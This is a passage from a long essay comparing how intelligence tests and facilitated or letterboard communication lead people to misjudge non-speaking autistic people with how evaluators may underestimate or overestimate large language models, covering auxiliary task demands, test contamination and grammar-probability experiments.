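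Morsanyi and Holyoak (2010), in *Analogical reasoning ability in autistic and typically developing children*, compared autistic and non-autistic children matched for IQ on two Wechsler subtests. If the Wechsler test had underestimated the autistic children, they should have done better than the others on Raven's. They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The matching may have hidden part of the difference, because one of the subtests was Block Design, on which autistic people usually score about as high as on Raven's.

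Changing the Wechsler test also changes the result. For the fourth edition of the children's version, the publisher dropped some timed subtests that required quick hand movements and added two untimed subtests of visual reasoning. *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum* reports that autistic children's non-verbal advantage over their verbal scores more than doubled, apparently because the earlier test of reasoning had also demanded speed and coordination.

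### Perception or reasoning

Raven's is a visual test, and many autistic people are unusually good at visual tasks, so their scores might reflect a perceptual strength more than general ability. Soulières and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which autistic and non-autistic people with the same Wechsler IQ solved Raven's items equally accurately. The autistic people were 23% faster on the easier items and 42% faster on the most complex ones, and relied more on visual areas of the brain. The equal accuracy is some evidence against the claim that the Wechsler test underestimates autistic people, because if it did, the autistic group should have solved more items than the non-autistic group.

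Kunda and Goel (2010), in *Thinking in Pictures as a Cognitive Account of Autism*, examined the hypothesis that some autistic people use pictures to solve problems that others solve with words, including those in Raven's. Someone who solves a problem in pictures has still solved it, and the harder items require abstract rules however a person represents them. Soulières and colleagues also found that autistic and non-autistic children had trouble with the same items, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two groups' error rates. We can't tell from a high score how well the person reasons about things that are hard to picture, such as an argument or somebody's motives.

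Meilleur, Berthiaume and colleagues (2014), in *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances*, looked for a separate perceptual ability by giving two visual and two listening tasks to 46 autistic and 46 non-autistic people. After allowing for intelligence, they found that performance on the visual and listening tasks was related in the autistic group but not in the non-autistic group. This suggests, in line with the objection to Raven's, that autistic people's perceptual strengths are partly independent of general intelligence. But the link persisted when they used Raven's to measure intelligence, so Raven's cannot simply be measuring the same perceptual ability.

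The Asperger results are also hard to explain by perception alone, because the children's Raven's scores followed their verbal IQ (a correlation of 0.75) much more closely than their non-verbal IQ (0.38). Long-term evidence about which test better predicts how autistic people learn and manage as they grow up would help settle the dispute. For now, a large difference between someone's scores on the two tests is a good reason to distrust the lower score, but doesn't prove the higher one is right.

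### Children who seemed untestable

The choice of test matters most for children who can barely take the usual one. In *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated* (2015), Courchesne, Meilleur and colleagues tested 30 autistic children aged 6 to 12 at two special schools in Montreal. Twelve used no meaningful words, ten used single words, and eight used fewer than five two-word phrases. Many could not point. Their schools regarded the children as "low-functioning".

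The researchers tried only the Wechsler subtests that do not require a spoken answer. Even so, no child completed the test, and only six completed any subtest. They also used what they call a strength-informed assessment, made up of tasks on which earlier research suggests autistic people do well. One was a version of Raven's in which the child puts a piece into a hole in a board, without having to speak or point. If a child did not see what to do, the examiner demonstrated with a jigsaw puzzle, removing a piece and gesturing for the child to put it back.

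Twenty-six of the 30 children completed this version. Seventeen scored at or above the 5th percentile, which the researchers count as the normal range. Eight were at or above the 50th, and three reached the 90th. Seven children had previously taken the Leiter, another intelligence test designed for children with language difficulties. Their median score was at the 2nd percentile on the Leiter and the 19th on Raven's. One of them went from the 14th percentile to the 90th.

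Almost all the children failed the Wechsler test, including those who did well on Raven's, so the schools could not tell from a failure which children could reason. In terms of Bayes' rule, a child was about equally likely to fail whether or not they could reason.

The results do not show that all of these children had ordinary or hidden high intelligence. As a group they scored at the 13th percentile, compared with the 63rd for non-autistic children of the same age. Nine scored below the 5th percentile and four had no score. The children with no words did worst, averaging about 13 items right out of 36, although guessing would give about six. Courchesne and colleagues say the low scorers may have very limited abilities, or the new assessment may also have failed to measure what they can do.

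The Raven's scores may also have been slightly too high. The non-autistic children had an average Wechsler IQ of 97, but their Raven's scores were equivalent to an IQ of about 105. If the Raven's norms raised everybody's score, some autistic children just above the 5th percentile may belong below it. The jigsaw training could also have helped, and the paper describes nothing comparable for the Wechsler subtests. Still, neither the norms nor the training accounts for a score at the 90th percentile.

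The other two tasks gave similar results. In one, children looked for a shape hidden in a larger drawing. Courchesne and colleagues compared 13 autistic children with 13 non-autistic children who had similar Raven's scores. Both groups found about the same number of shapes, but the autistic children were faster, averaging 10 seconds compared with 16. The usual instructions forbid turning the target shape, but many of the autistic children could not understand this rule, so the researchers dropped it for everyone. Many of the autistic children then turned the shape to work out where it was hidden, which would have counted as a mistake under the usual rules.

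*Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood* (Courchesne, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with the same first author as the Montreal study, warns against expecting too much from such strengths. It describes C.A., a teenager who had absolute pitch and could work out the day of the week for a given date. His parents hoped to build on these talents. He scored at the 13th percentile on Raven's and the 3rd on the Wechsler test, and his understanding of spoken words was below the 1st. The contrast between what he could and could not do well made him anxious and frustrated. He made better progress when the adults around him stopped trying to turn his interests into school results.

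### Facilitated communication

People who had watched professionals underestimate autistic children had good reason to welcome facilitated communication, which seemed to reveal what the children were thinking. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person points to letters or types. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a defence of the method, explains that the support should steady the person's movement and fade as their typing improves. People whom schools had thought unable to read began to produce fluent sentences, although the facilitator could usually have written those sentences too.

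A message-passing test can establish who the author is. The experimenter shows the typist a picture and asks for its name, having arranged things so that the facilitator cannot see the typist's picture. The facilitator sees the same picture on some trials and a different one or none on others, without knowing which kind of trial it is. The facilitator then supports the typist's hand as usual, and the experimenter compares the typed word with the two pictures. Suppose the typist sees a boat:

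| The facilitator sees | Typed word if the typist is the author | Typed word if the facilitator is the author |
|---|---|---|
| The same boat | boat | boat |
| A shoe | boat | shoe |
| Nothing | boat | a guess, or nothing |

Everyday conversations are mostly like the trials in which the typist and the facilitator both saw a boat. A mother facilitating her son's typing often knows the answer when she asks what he did at school, so a correct reply doesn't show which of them composed it. The trials with different pictures are the most informative. Anxiety might make someone type nonsense, or nothing, but it cannot explain why they would type the name of a picture that only the facilitator has seen.

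In the 1990s, facilitated communication failed such tests. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) think the tests are unfair, but acknowledge in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* that typists rarely named their own picture and sometimes named the facilitator's. The systematic review *Facilitated communication and authorship* found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018) reviewed later research in *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence* and found no study showing that the disabled person was the author. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), who are more sympathetic to the method, say in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* that most, but not all, controlled studies failed to confirm authorship.

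Facilitators can write the messages without meaning to and mistake their own knowledge for someone else's. In Berlin in the early 1900s, people made the same mistake with a horse called Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had him questioned both by people who knew the answer and by people who did not, and found that Hans needed to see someone who knew it. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner made a tiny movement of the head, and Hans stopped. Most questioners had no idea they were doing it.

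The comparison likens the questioners to the facilitators, not the horse to the typists. Pfungst's result was good evidence that Hans could not do arithmetic, but a failed message-passing test shows only that the typist did not write the message. The typist may still understand speech or reason well, as some of the Montreal children did. Mistaking the facilitator's words for the typist's can make it harder to find out what the typist understands or wants.

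*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* reports traces of both the typist's and the facilitator's style in facilitated texts, which is evidence that the typist was not completely passive. But the analysis cannot separate the two people's contributions sentence by sentence, and it does not show whose ideas the texts express.

### Spelling on letterboards

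In newer methods, such as "spelling to communicate" and the "rapid prompting method", the helper holds a letterboard and encourages the speller but usually does not touch them. This removes the most obvious way to influence the spelling, but the helper could still give cues by moving the board slightly or by speaking.

In *MAHA's Treatments for Autism*, Allen (2026) reports that a US federal autism panel called in April 2026 for the government to pay for training in assisted spelling, although leading professional organisations do not believe the method works. Elizabeth Bonker, a panel member who cannot speak, made the proposal. "We are misunderstood and underestimated," she typed on a keyboard that her mother held. The Montreal study gives that claim some support, but it cannot show who composed the sentence. Some sceptics call it dangerous to believe in spelling. In *Why Wouldn't You Try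 It?*, on the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's blog, Strauss (2026) replies that the danger lies in disbelief.

Ralf Schlosser, an expert on communication aids, and his colleagues have twice searched for studies that directly test who is writing the messages. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that their 2017 search found 108 studies mentioning rapid prompting, none of which used message passing. Their new review found 5,856 publications on rapid prompting and its variants, and again no adequate test. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, objects that the review excluded other kinds of evidence, such as eye movements. A message-passing study from 2018 found no sign of authentic communication, but it had only one speller, and its authors withdrew it before publication after his mother revoked her consent.

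Jaswal's eye-tracking study is the best-known evidence on the other side. Nine non-speaking autistic adults, each with more than two years' experience using letterboards, wore cameras that recorded where they looked. A familiar assistant read them an article and held the board while they answered 24 questions. They pointed to about one letter per second, and 94% of the letters were correct for the word they were spelling. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second earlier. They paused longer before a new word than within one, and were quicker with common pairs of letters, as fluent typists are.

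Jaswal and colleagues argue that nobody could detect, decode and act on a cue for one of 26 letters that quickly. The eye movements are good evidence that the assistant did not simply move the board under a passive finger. But their argument about speed holds only if every letter needs a separate cue. Someone who knows English spelling could finish "sunflower" alone after help with the first few letters. The pauses between words could also come from the assistant, who has to plan words too. Nobody has shown that the assistant gave cues, but the experiment cannot rule it out, because the same assistant worked with all nine people and had read the article.

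The group's next experiment did not depend on an assistant to choose letters. For *Literacy in nonspeaking autistic people* (2024), Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell had 31 autistic adolescents and adults with little or no speech play an iPad game, tapping each letter as it lit up. Some sequences spelled sentences the players had just heard, while others were meaningless, according to the University of Virginia's *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak*. Someone who can spell should anticipate the next letter in a sentence and tap it sooner. IFLScience reports that more than half of the players were significantly faster when the letters were predictable, and that 31 people are too few to estimate how common such literacy is.

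This is better evidence of an underestimated ability, because the light already marks the right letter and a helper can add little. But it shows only that a person knows how words are spelled, which doesn't establish that they wrote a particular message. *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, on a site critical of facilitated communication, says that the players use spelling to communicate and that their experience may not be typical of other non-speaking people. It argues that only controlled message-passing tests could settle whether the method works.

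Jaswal and his colleagues avoid those tests because non-speaking children get little practice at telling adults things the adults do not know. Talking children practise this for years, but letterboard lessons use material the assistant already knows. An unfamiliar experiment may also make spellers anxious. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (2026), Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues call for more research on these methods, but The Transmitter quotes them as saying that more message-passing studies "are not what we have in mind". David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the article, disagrees. He thinks some autistic people may benefit from the methods, and that message passing with enough participants is a reasonable way to find out which ones.

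The controlled test Amaral suggests would help both sides. Without one, a believer can mistake a parent's words for the child's, and a sceptic can dismiss words that are the child's. The failures of the 1990s are a strong reason for doubt, but they came from a method in which the facilitator held the typist's hand, so they cannot show who wrote every message on a letterboard today.

An experimenter could also allow for the objections about practice and anxiety. Spellers could spend several weeks in a familiar room learning to tell their assistant things the assistant does not know. In the test, the speller and assistant would wear headphones and hear either the same question or different ones, without knowing which. A speller who was too anxious to answer would do badly whether or not the questions matched. One who relied on the assistant's cues would do well only when they matched, and one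 who wrote independently would do about equally well either way.

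## Whether the argument carries over from people to machines

If teachers, strangers and test designers misjudge people whose minds work differently from theirs, it seems likely that evaluators misjudge AI systems, which differ from them far more. Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators often misjudge minds that work differently from their own.
2. They do so because they treat their own way of working as the standard, and not because of anything peculiar to autism.
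3. AI systems work differently from the people who evaluate them.
4. Therefore, evaluators probably misjudge AI systems too.

This is mainly an argument by analogy. Findings about people support a conclusion about AI only if the two cases share whatever caused the findings.

No experiment seems to test the argument directly. Researchers who combine double empathy and AI usually treat the AI system as a helper or a judge. *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of LLMs that coaches non-autistic people in talking with autistic partners. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reports that some LLMs treat breakdowns between autistic and non-autistic people as one-sided, and Haroon, Haroon and colleagues found that ChatGPT called autistic people's communication tactless. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic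 stress test for psychotherapy and health care* (Niederlohmann, 2026) suggests that clinicians may record a patient's lack of eye contact as poor cooperation, and that AI systems trained on such records could learn the same mistake. In all this work, the people misjudged are autistic. The closest arguments about misjudged AI come from philosophy and animal research.

### Testing the premises

The evidence that people misjudge minds unlike their own is strong for first impressions of autistic people and weaker for failures of understanding. Critics writing in Neuroscience News take the central claim of double empathy to be that similar people have more empathy for each other, and they conclude that this claim is not well supported. *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* calls double empathy an urgently needed alternative to mainstream autism research.

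Research on animals adds some support. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) describes how scientists resisted evidence of intelligence in crows and bees. In one experiment, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee do it. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one further away, so they were not simply copying. Gilestro, a neurobiologist whose laboratory studies insect cognition, says sceptics still dismissed such findings as reflexes.

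Gilestro's examples are all cases in which the sceptics were wrong, but with Clever Hans and facilitated communication it was the believers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a simpler example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, using photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror, and the robot's is the output of a program. The premise that people misjudge unfamiliar minds is therefore plausible only if it covers mistakes in both directions.

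Evidence is mixed for the premise that people fail to understand others because they use themselves as the standard. If that were the cause, autistic viewers should have read autistic people's animations best, and they did not. The intelligence tests support the premise better. Some of the Montreal children who could not complete a single Wechsler subtest did well on Raven's, which suggests that the Wechsler test required something its designers took for granted.

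AI systems work differently from their evaluators. Models such as GPT-4 learned from tens of thousands of times more words than a child hears, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024). However, the premise about people and the premise about AI use "differently" in different senses. The students who judged autistic speakers harshly were reacting to how the speakers looked and sounded. An LLM's workings are strange, but its prose is familiar because it learned from human writing. A bias against unfamiliar style therefore gives little reason to think people underestimate an LLM in conversation.

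The lesson about tests carries over better, because a test can be unfair to a system whatever the system's cognitive style. Evaluators can also check for unfairness without relying on the analogy with people, by changing a test and seeing whether a model's score changes.

### The case that evaluators underestimate AI

Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that an LLM that fails a test of some capacity must lack that capacity. They argue that a competent model can fail because of an auxiliary task demand, because of too little computation before the answer, or because another process inside the network, such as recall of memorised answers, interferes with the output of a sound general method it has learned. Similarly, a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other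 language interfere.

Evaluators easily overlook auxiliary task demands because what is trivial for a person may not be for a model. Early LLMs often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. Gilestro points out that these models received text as tokens and had no direct access to the spelling. The mistake mattered to anyone who needed letters counted, but it was weak evidence about whether the models understood what a strawberry is. Similarly, few people can multiply 347 by 892 instantly, but nobody concludes from this that people don't understand multiplication.

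The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, affects how evaluators judge a model's successes. An evaluator sees a model do as well as people, learns that it uses a different method and concludes that it lacks the real ability. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the method only has to be general and robust. They also consider the objection that human thought may be the only proper standard, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and LLMs learned from human text. They accept human thought as a place to start looking but not as a requirement. If the definition of a capacity includes the physical makeup of a brain, no computer can have that capacity, and no experiment could bear on the question.

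This is a good reply, but anyone who credits a model with an alien form of competence then has to show that the model's method works on new cases, which a high score on familiar ones does not establish.

In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals against an inflated picture of human ability. Millière applies the idea to grammar tests, where a researcher may expect a model to be almost perfect but excuse a person's mistakes as slips. The remedy is to give people the same test and count their mistakes too.

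The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" in 1999 for the refusal to consider that animals might have humanlike traits, however they behave. Gilestro sees the same refusal in debates about LLMs. But de Waal's reason for rejecting it in animals does not fully transfer to LLMs. He argued that when two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. Chimpanzees and humans share ancestors, so the same behaviour may well have the same cause. An LLM, by contrast, resembles us because its training rewarded it for reproducing what people write. Dismissing the evidence in advance is still a mistake, but similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar mind in an LLM than in a chimpanzee.

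The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines must distinguish competence from performance. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues discuss his case for fair comparison alongside the two opposite errors. A fair comparison gives people and machines equivalent instructions, examples, time and aids. Millière and Rathkopf describe an unfair comparison in which people received training and feedback on difficult sentences but the models received neither. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

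### Scepticism that no evidence could change

Gilestro's "mimicry trap" is a pattern of reasoning in which a sceptic is already committed to the view that a certain kind of being lacks an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic accepts that it happened but calls it imitation, and would do the same with any future evidence.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772, eighteen prominent citizens questioned her to establish whether she could have written it and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without naming any technical fault in her verse. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in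 arguments about LLMs.

He proposes seven tests for recognising the trap:

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Sign of the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What result would change your mind? | None would |
| Invisible absence | Can anyone observe what you say is missing? | The missing quality has no observable effects |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion depend on what the system does? | It follows from what the system is |
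| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a stricter one |
| Goal-post | Did you accept this criterion before a system met it? | The criterion changes after each success |
| Mechanism | Are you objecting to the result or to the method? | The method alone rules the result out |
| Contamination | Does learning from data count against the system? | Training disqualifies a model, but education doesn't disqualify a person |

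Gilestro thinks failing any of the top three is enough to identify the trap. The other four describe moves that are sometimes reasonable but are suspicious when someone makes them regardless of the evidence. For example, it is reasonable to ask whether a model saw the test questions in training, as GPT-5.2 evidently had in OpenAI's audit, but not to assume without checking that this explains every success, particularly when the problem had no known solution. Gilestro cites an agent built on Google's Gemini that solved five open problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its solutions appeared to be new after its developers searched its reasoning for signs of copying.

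He condenses the first three tests into a single challenge, the concession test. Sceptics must say in advance what an AI system would have to do to change their minds. The criterion must be measurable and must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with a missing quality that has no observable effects. Let E stand for "real" intelligence of this hidden kind. In terms of odds, the rule is

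P(E | data) / P(not E | data) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(data | E) / P(data | not E)]

If the data are equally probable with and without E, the last fraction is 1 and the odds never change. Someone who began by denying E will deny it just as firmly after any experiment.

Gilestro's main contemporary example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that LLMs have no intelligence however well they perform. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, Floridi defines intelligence as requiring the processing of meanings and describes LLMs as processing only the form of text. The conclusion follows, but no experiment can test it unless someone says how to tell whether a system is processing meanings. Gilestro would withdraw this objection if Floridi or a supporter supplied such a criterion.

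The tests identify bad reasoning, but a conclusion held for bad reasons can still be true. Gilestro also applies them too readily in at least one case. Loru and colleagues compared six LLMs with non-experts at judging the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. The researchers nevertheless described the models' judgements as an illusion of knowledge based on associations between words. Gilestro considers this a clear double standard and says it fails the falsifiability test. But a model could have learned a well-known outlet's reputation from its training text without being able to assess an article. An evaluator could check this by giving the model articles from unknown outlets, so the researchers' claim is falsifiable.

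Gilestro accepts that LLMs may lack goals of their own, or a connection between words and the things they refer to, as long as sceptics say what evidence would show otherwise. The same demand applies to believers, and he suggests asking which failures should lower our estimate of a system's intelligence.

### The case that evaluators overestimate AI

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together likely sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". They also warned that fluent text misleads readers into thinking the model understands it. Gilestro grants that the description suited models of the time, such as GPT-2, but he argues that a system's training method does not determine what it learns. For instance, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board.

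That is a good answer to the claim that LLMs only track which words occur together, but it does not answer the warning about readers. People may trust fluent text too much even if the system that wrote it understands a great deal. An article in Scientific American uses the word "epistemia" for this mistake of treating plausible language as a substitute for truth. The article also claims that a model cannot represent truth at all, but readers' gullibility is not evidence about a model's internal workings.

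Mitchell gives several reasons why a high test score may overstate what a model can do. The questions may have been in its training data, or it may piece together answers from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. It may also exploit accidental patterns in the questions. Many tests were also designed for people, and their construct validity, or how well they measure what they claim to measure, depends on how people think. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has probably learned to reason about patients, since few people could memorise enough to pass otherwise. An LLM can store far more text, so the same score is weaker evidence that it can reason about patients.

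Mitchell wants researchers to treat machines as they already treat babies, so it would be hard to accuse her of a double standard. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants later reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the character that pushed the climber down. The original team objected that the new scenes made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024 a repeat of the original experiment across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

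The main reply to Mitchell is that a test with poor construct validity can err in either direction. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, reports both kinds of error in AI models given visual puzzles as text and as images. Accuracy alone overestimated the models' grasp of the intended ideas in the text version and underestimated it in the image version. Mitchell also does not assume that machine understanding must resemble ours. In a 2023 survey of the debate, she and David Krakauer called for a science that could study different modes of understanding.

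The linguist Roni Katzir challenges the argument for underestimation more directly. A person who loses track of a long sentence can often work it out with more time or a pencil, which shows that they knew the grammar. Psychologists can therefore attribute the failure to tiredness, distraction or limited memory. Katzir argues that a language model's failures can't be explained in a comparable way, so they show the limits of its competence.

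Millière partly agrees. He says that an unfair test of a model is not quite what linguists mean by a gap between competence and performance, and that a closer match is a network in which one mechanism overrides another that would have given the right answer. A stronger reply is that reasoning models can succeed on problems they had failed when they are allowed more written working, much as extra time helps a person. To excuse any particular failure, though, the evaluator has to find a change of conditions that lets the model succeed without giving away the answer. If a serious search finds no such change, Katzir's reading becomes the more likely one.

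Evaluators also need to say which system they are testing. An LLM that fails to multiply two long numbers may succeed with a calculator program. The failure is still good evidence about the LLM alone, because the success shows what the LLM and the calculator can do together.

### Where the comparison fails

Autistic people have human bodies and childhoods, like the people who judge them, and they grow up in the same families and schools as everyone else. An evaluator can therefore reasonably assume that a child who doesn't speak gets tired, wants things and has learned from years of experience, even if no test has shown it. Millière and Rathkopf note that psychological experiments on people depend on many such background assumptions, and that we have no reason to take them for granted with LLMs.

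Autistic people can also explain what someone judging them has got wrong, in speech, in writing or by other means, as John Elder Robison and Milton have done. An LLM can produce a fluent account of itself too, but it learned to do so from accounts people wrote.

*Beyond Keywords* (2025) shows how little an LLM's account of itself may be worth. The researchers gave several LLMs a questionnaire that measures autistic traits in people, and none reached the threshold for autism. They concluded that the popular association of AI with autism is unfounded. They were right, but the questionnaire is poor evidence for that conclusion, because it asks about a person's life, and an LLM has no such life to report. The researchers themselves suggest that the models may have learned to give socially acceptable answers.

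The double empathy problem is also mutual, meaning that each side misunderstands the other, whereas the argument about AI requires only that the evaluator be wrong about the system. It doesn't require the system to have a point of view, and the experiments on autistic people give no reason to assume that it has one.

The most important difference for evaluation is that an LLM's style is familiar even though its ability is in question. Observers tend to underestimate autistic people because they mistake an unusual tone of voice or a lack of eye contact for a lack of ability. LLMs' training on human text and examples of good answers would give them an acceptable style whether or not they understood the subject.

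A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80% of people who understand a topic can explain it fluently, and only 10% of those who don't understand it can. For an LLM, suppose the figures are 99% and 90%, because it writes fluently about almost anything. In both cases, the evaluator starts with a 50% chance that the writer understands and then reads a fluent explanation:

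| Writer | Fluent if they understand | Fluent if they don't | Chance of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | 10% | about 89% |
| An LLM | 99% | 90% | about 52% |

An evaluator who judges the LLM by the figures for people will put the chance that it understands at 89%, when the evidence justifies only 52%. We learn the human figures from a lifetime of conversation and apply them without noticing. This is anthropomorphic bias, crediting a non-human system with human capacities without sufficient evidence, and it makes overestimation a larger risk for AI than for people. The risk is greater still because companies gain from high scores. Mitchell quotes a group of scholars who say that AI companies test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about reasoning or understanding.

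People do sometimes judge AI more harshly because it is AI. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which judges who didn't know the source often found LLMs' replies more empathic than people's. But recipients felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from AI. A familiar style can therefore raise people's opinion of a reply when they don't know its source, while prejudice can lower their opinion of the same reply when they do. Neither reaction shows how well the system understood the person it was answering.

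### The history of comparing autistic people with machines

Some people object to any argument that mentions autistic people and machines together, because people have often used that comparison to deny autistic people's humanity. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can recur unintentionally. The team, led by an autistic researcher, recruited 16 people in the United States who design, build or study chatbots, robots and similar systems. Each gave two interviews and completed two surveys about their work and their views on disability.

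The interviewees described what made a system seem human and what made it seem "robotic" or "uncanny". One thought text-only communication was too robotic. Another worried that advice in a monotone would make a chatbot seem less human, and said that people differ from robots because they can infer someone's inner state from subtle cues. Rizvi and colleagues point out that many autistic people prefer to communicate by text, and that others have long called autistic people robotic or accused them of lacking a theory of mind. If designers treat these traits as the opposite of human, users of their products may learn to do the same. Twelve of the 16 interviewees did not discuss how their work might influence other designers or users, particularly what those people consider normal communication.

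The study is small, and its participants were talking about machines; the researchers made the connection to stereotypes of autistic people. The interviews also cannot show that such products change how anyone treats autistic people. Still, the overlap in vocabulary is hard to dismiss. Rizvi's dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), reviews research on robots and autism and finds that the more humanlike robots often acted as mentors, guiding autistic people towards supposedly normal behaviour. Only 13.9% of the studies reviewed used robots that did not look human, although autistic children tend to prefer them.

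The objection defeats any version of the argument that treats autistic people and AI systems as alike. It does not rule out comparing the mistakes evaluators make, but it affects how to compare them. The argument "They misjudged autistic people, so they are misjudging AI" uses a history of harm to people to argue for a product, and it is weak anyway because the two cases differ in many ways.

Disability scholars suggest a better reason for considering the two kinds of mistake together. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise how AI researchers measure general intelligence against "human baselines" and prize skills such as mathematics and fluent English. They argue that such measures neglect other forms of human intelligence, including communication by gaze and gesture. A judge who treats fluent language as the sign of intelligence is likely to underestimate a child who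 doesn't speak and to overestimate a chatbot. Tang and colleagues want disabled people's knowledge and experience to shape how researchers build and evaluate AI, which would make evaluators less likely to mistake a familiar way of communicating for intelligence.

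## Experiments in which a changed test turns failure into success

Researchers have changed the test for LLMs, as the Montreal study did for autistic children. They test the same capacity, alter something else about the test and see whether the score rises. If it does, they usually blame the earlier failure on an auxiliary task demand. But almost every test has some incidental feature that a model's defender could blame, so this explanation needs checking.

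### What makes a demand auxiliary

Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary demand to lower performance and to be conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to show that removing a demand differs from making a test easier. Using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic easier, whereas taking a sum out of a word problem removes a reading demand but leaves the arithmetic just as hard.

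The changed test must also not give away the answer, so a system without the capacity should still fail it. Whoever proposes the diagnosis should be able to predict which models will improve, or on which questions. Without such predictions, they could excuse any failure by naming a new demand afterwards.

### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tried both methods on 735 pairs of sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They used six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families.

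Comparing the probabilities a model gave to two sentences nearly always produced a better score than asking it about them. When asked, models that could do the task at all did better if they were shown both sentences together than if they had to say yes or no to each. In a small trial in Chinese, however, GPT-3.5 did better when asked, scoring about 80% compared with 60% by probabilities. Hu and Levy suggest that the Chinese wording of the question may have helped a model trained mainly on English.

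Hu and Frank turned the idea of an auxiliary demand into a prediction. Extra demands trip up younger children more than older ones, so they should also trip up smaller models more than larger ones. They tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable settings in the network. For grammar, they measured the gap between the two methods in log odds:

gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

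Here p₁ is the share of correct answers when the model is scored by the probabilities it assigns, and p₂ is the share when it is asked directly. For example, invented scores of 90% and 60% give a gap of 1.79, while invented scores of 95% and 90% give a gap of 0.75.

The gap did shrink as models grew for grammar, for predicting the last word of a passage and for number puzzles. In the easier version of the puzzles, the model chose from a list instead of producing the answer. The gap did not change reliably for a fourth task, trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The grammar result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families did little better than guessing when asked, whatever their size. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

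The test method mattered in a dispute over whether LLMs know grammar. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical. They concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and tended to say yes. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues paired each sentence with a nearly identical one and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. People had scored only 47.1% on that construction, slightly worse than guessing.

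Dentella's group replied that judging people and models by different standards overestimates the models. This is a reasonable objection to using probabilities, which can't be measured in people. But Hu and colleagues had also given the models exactly the question people saw, which asked for one letter if the sentence was correct and another if it was not. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than people, even when scored by Dentella's method. Two older models stayed near chance on this question, although their probabilities tracked human judgments well. The more improbable a sentence was under the model compared with its partner, the less often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

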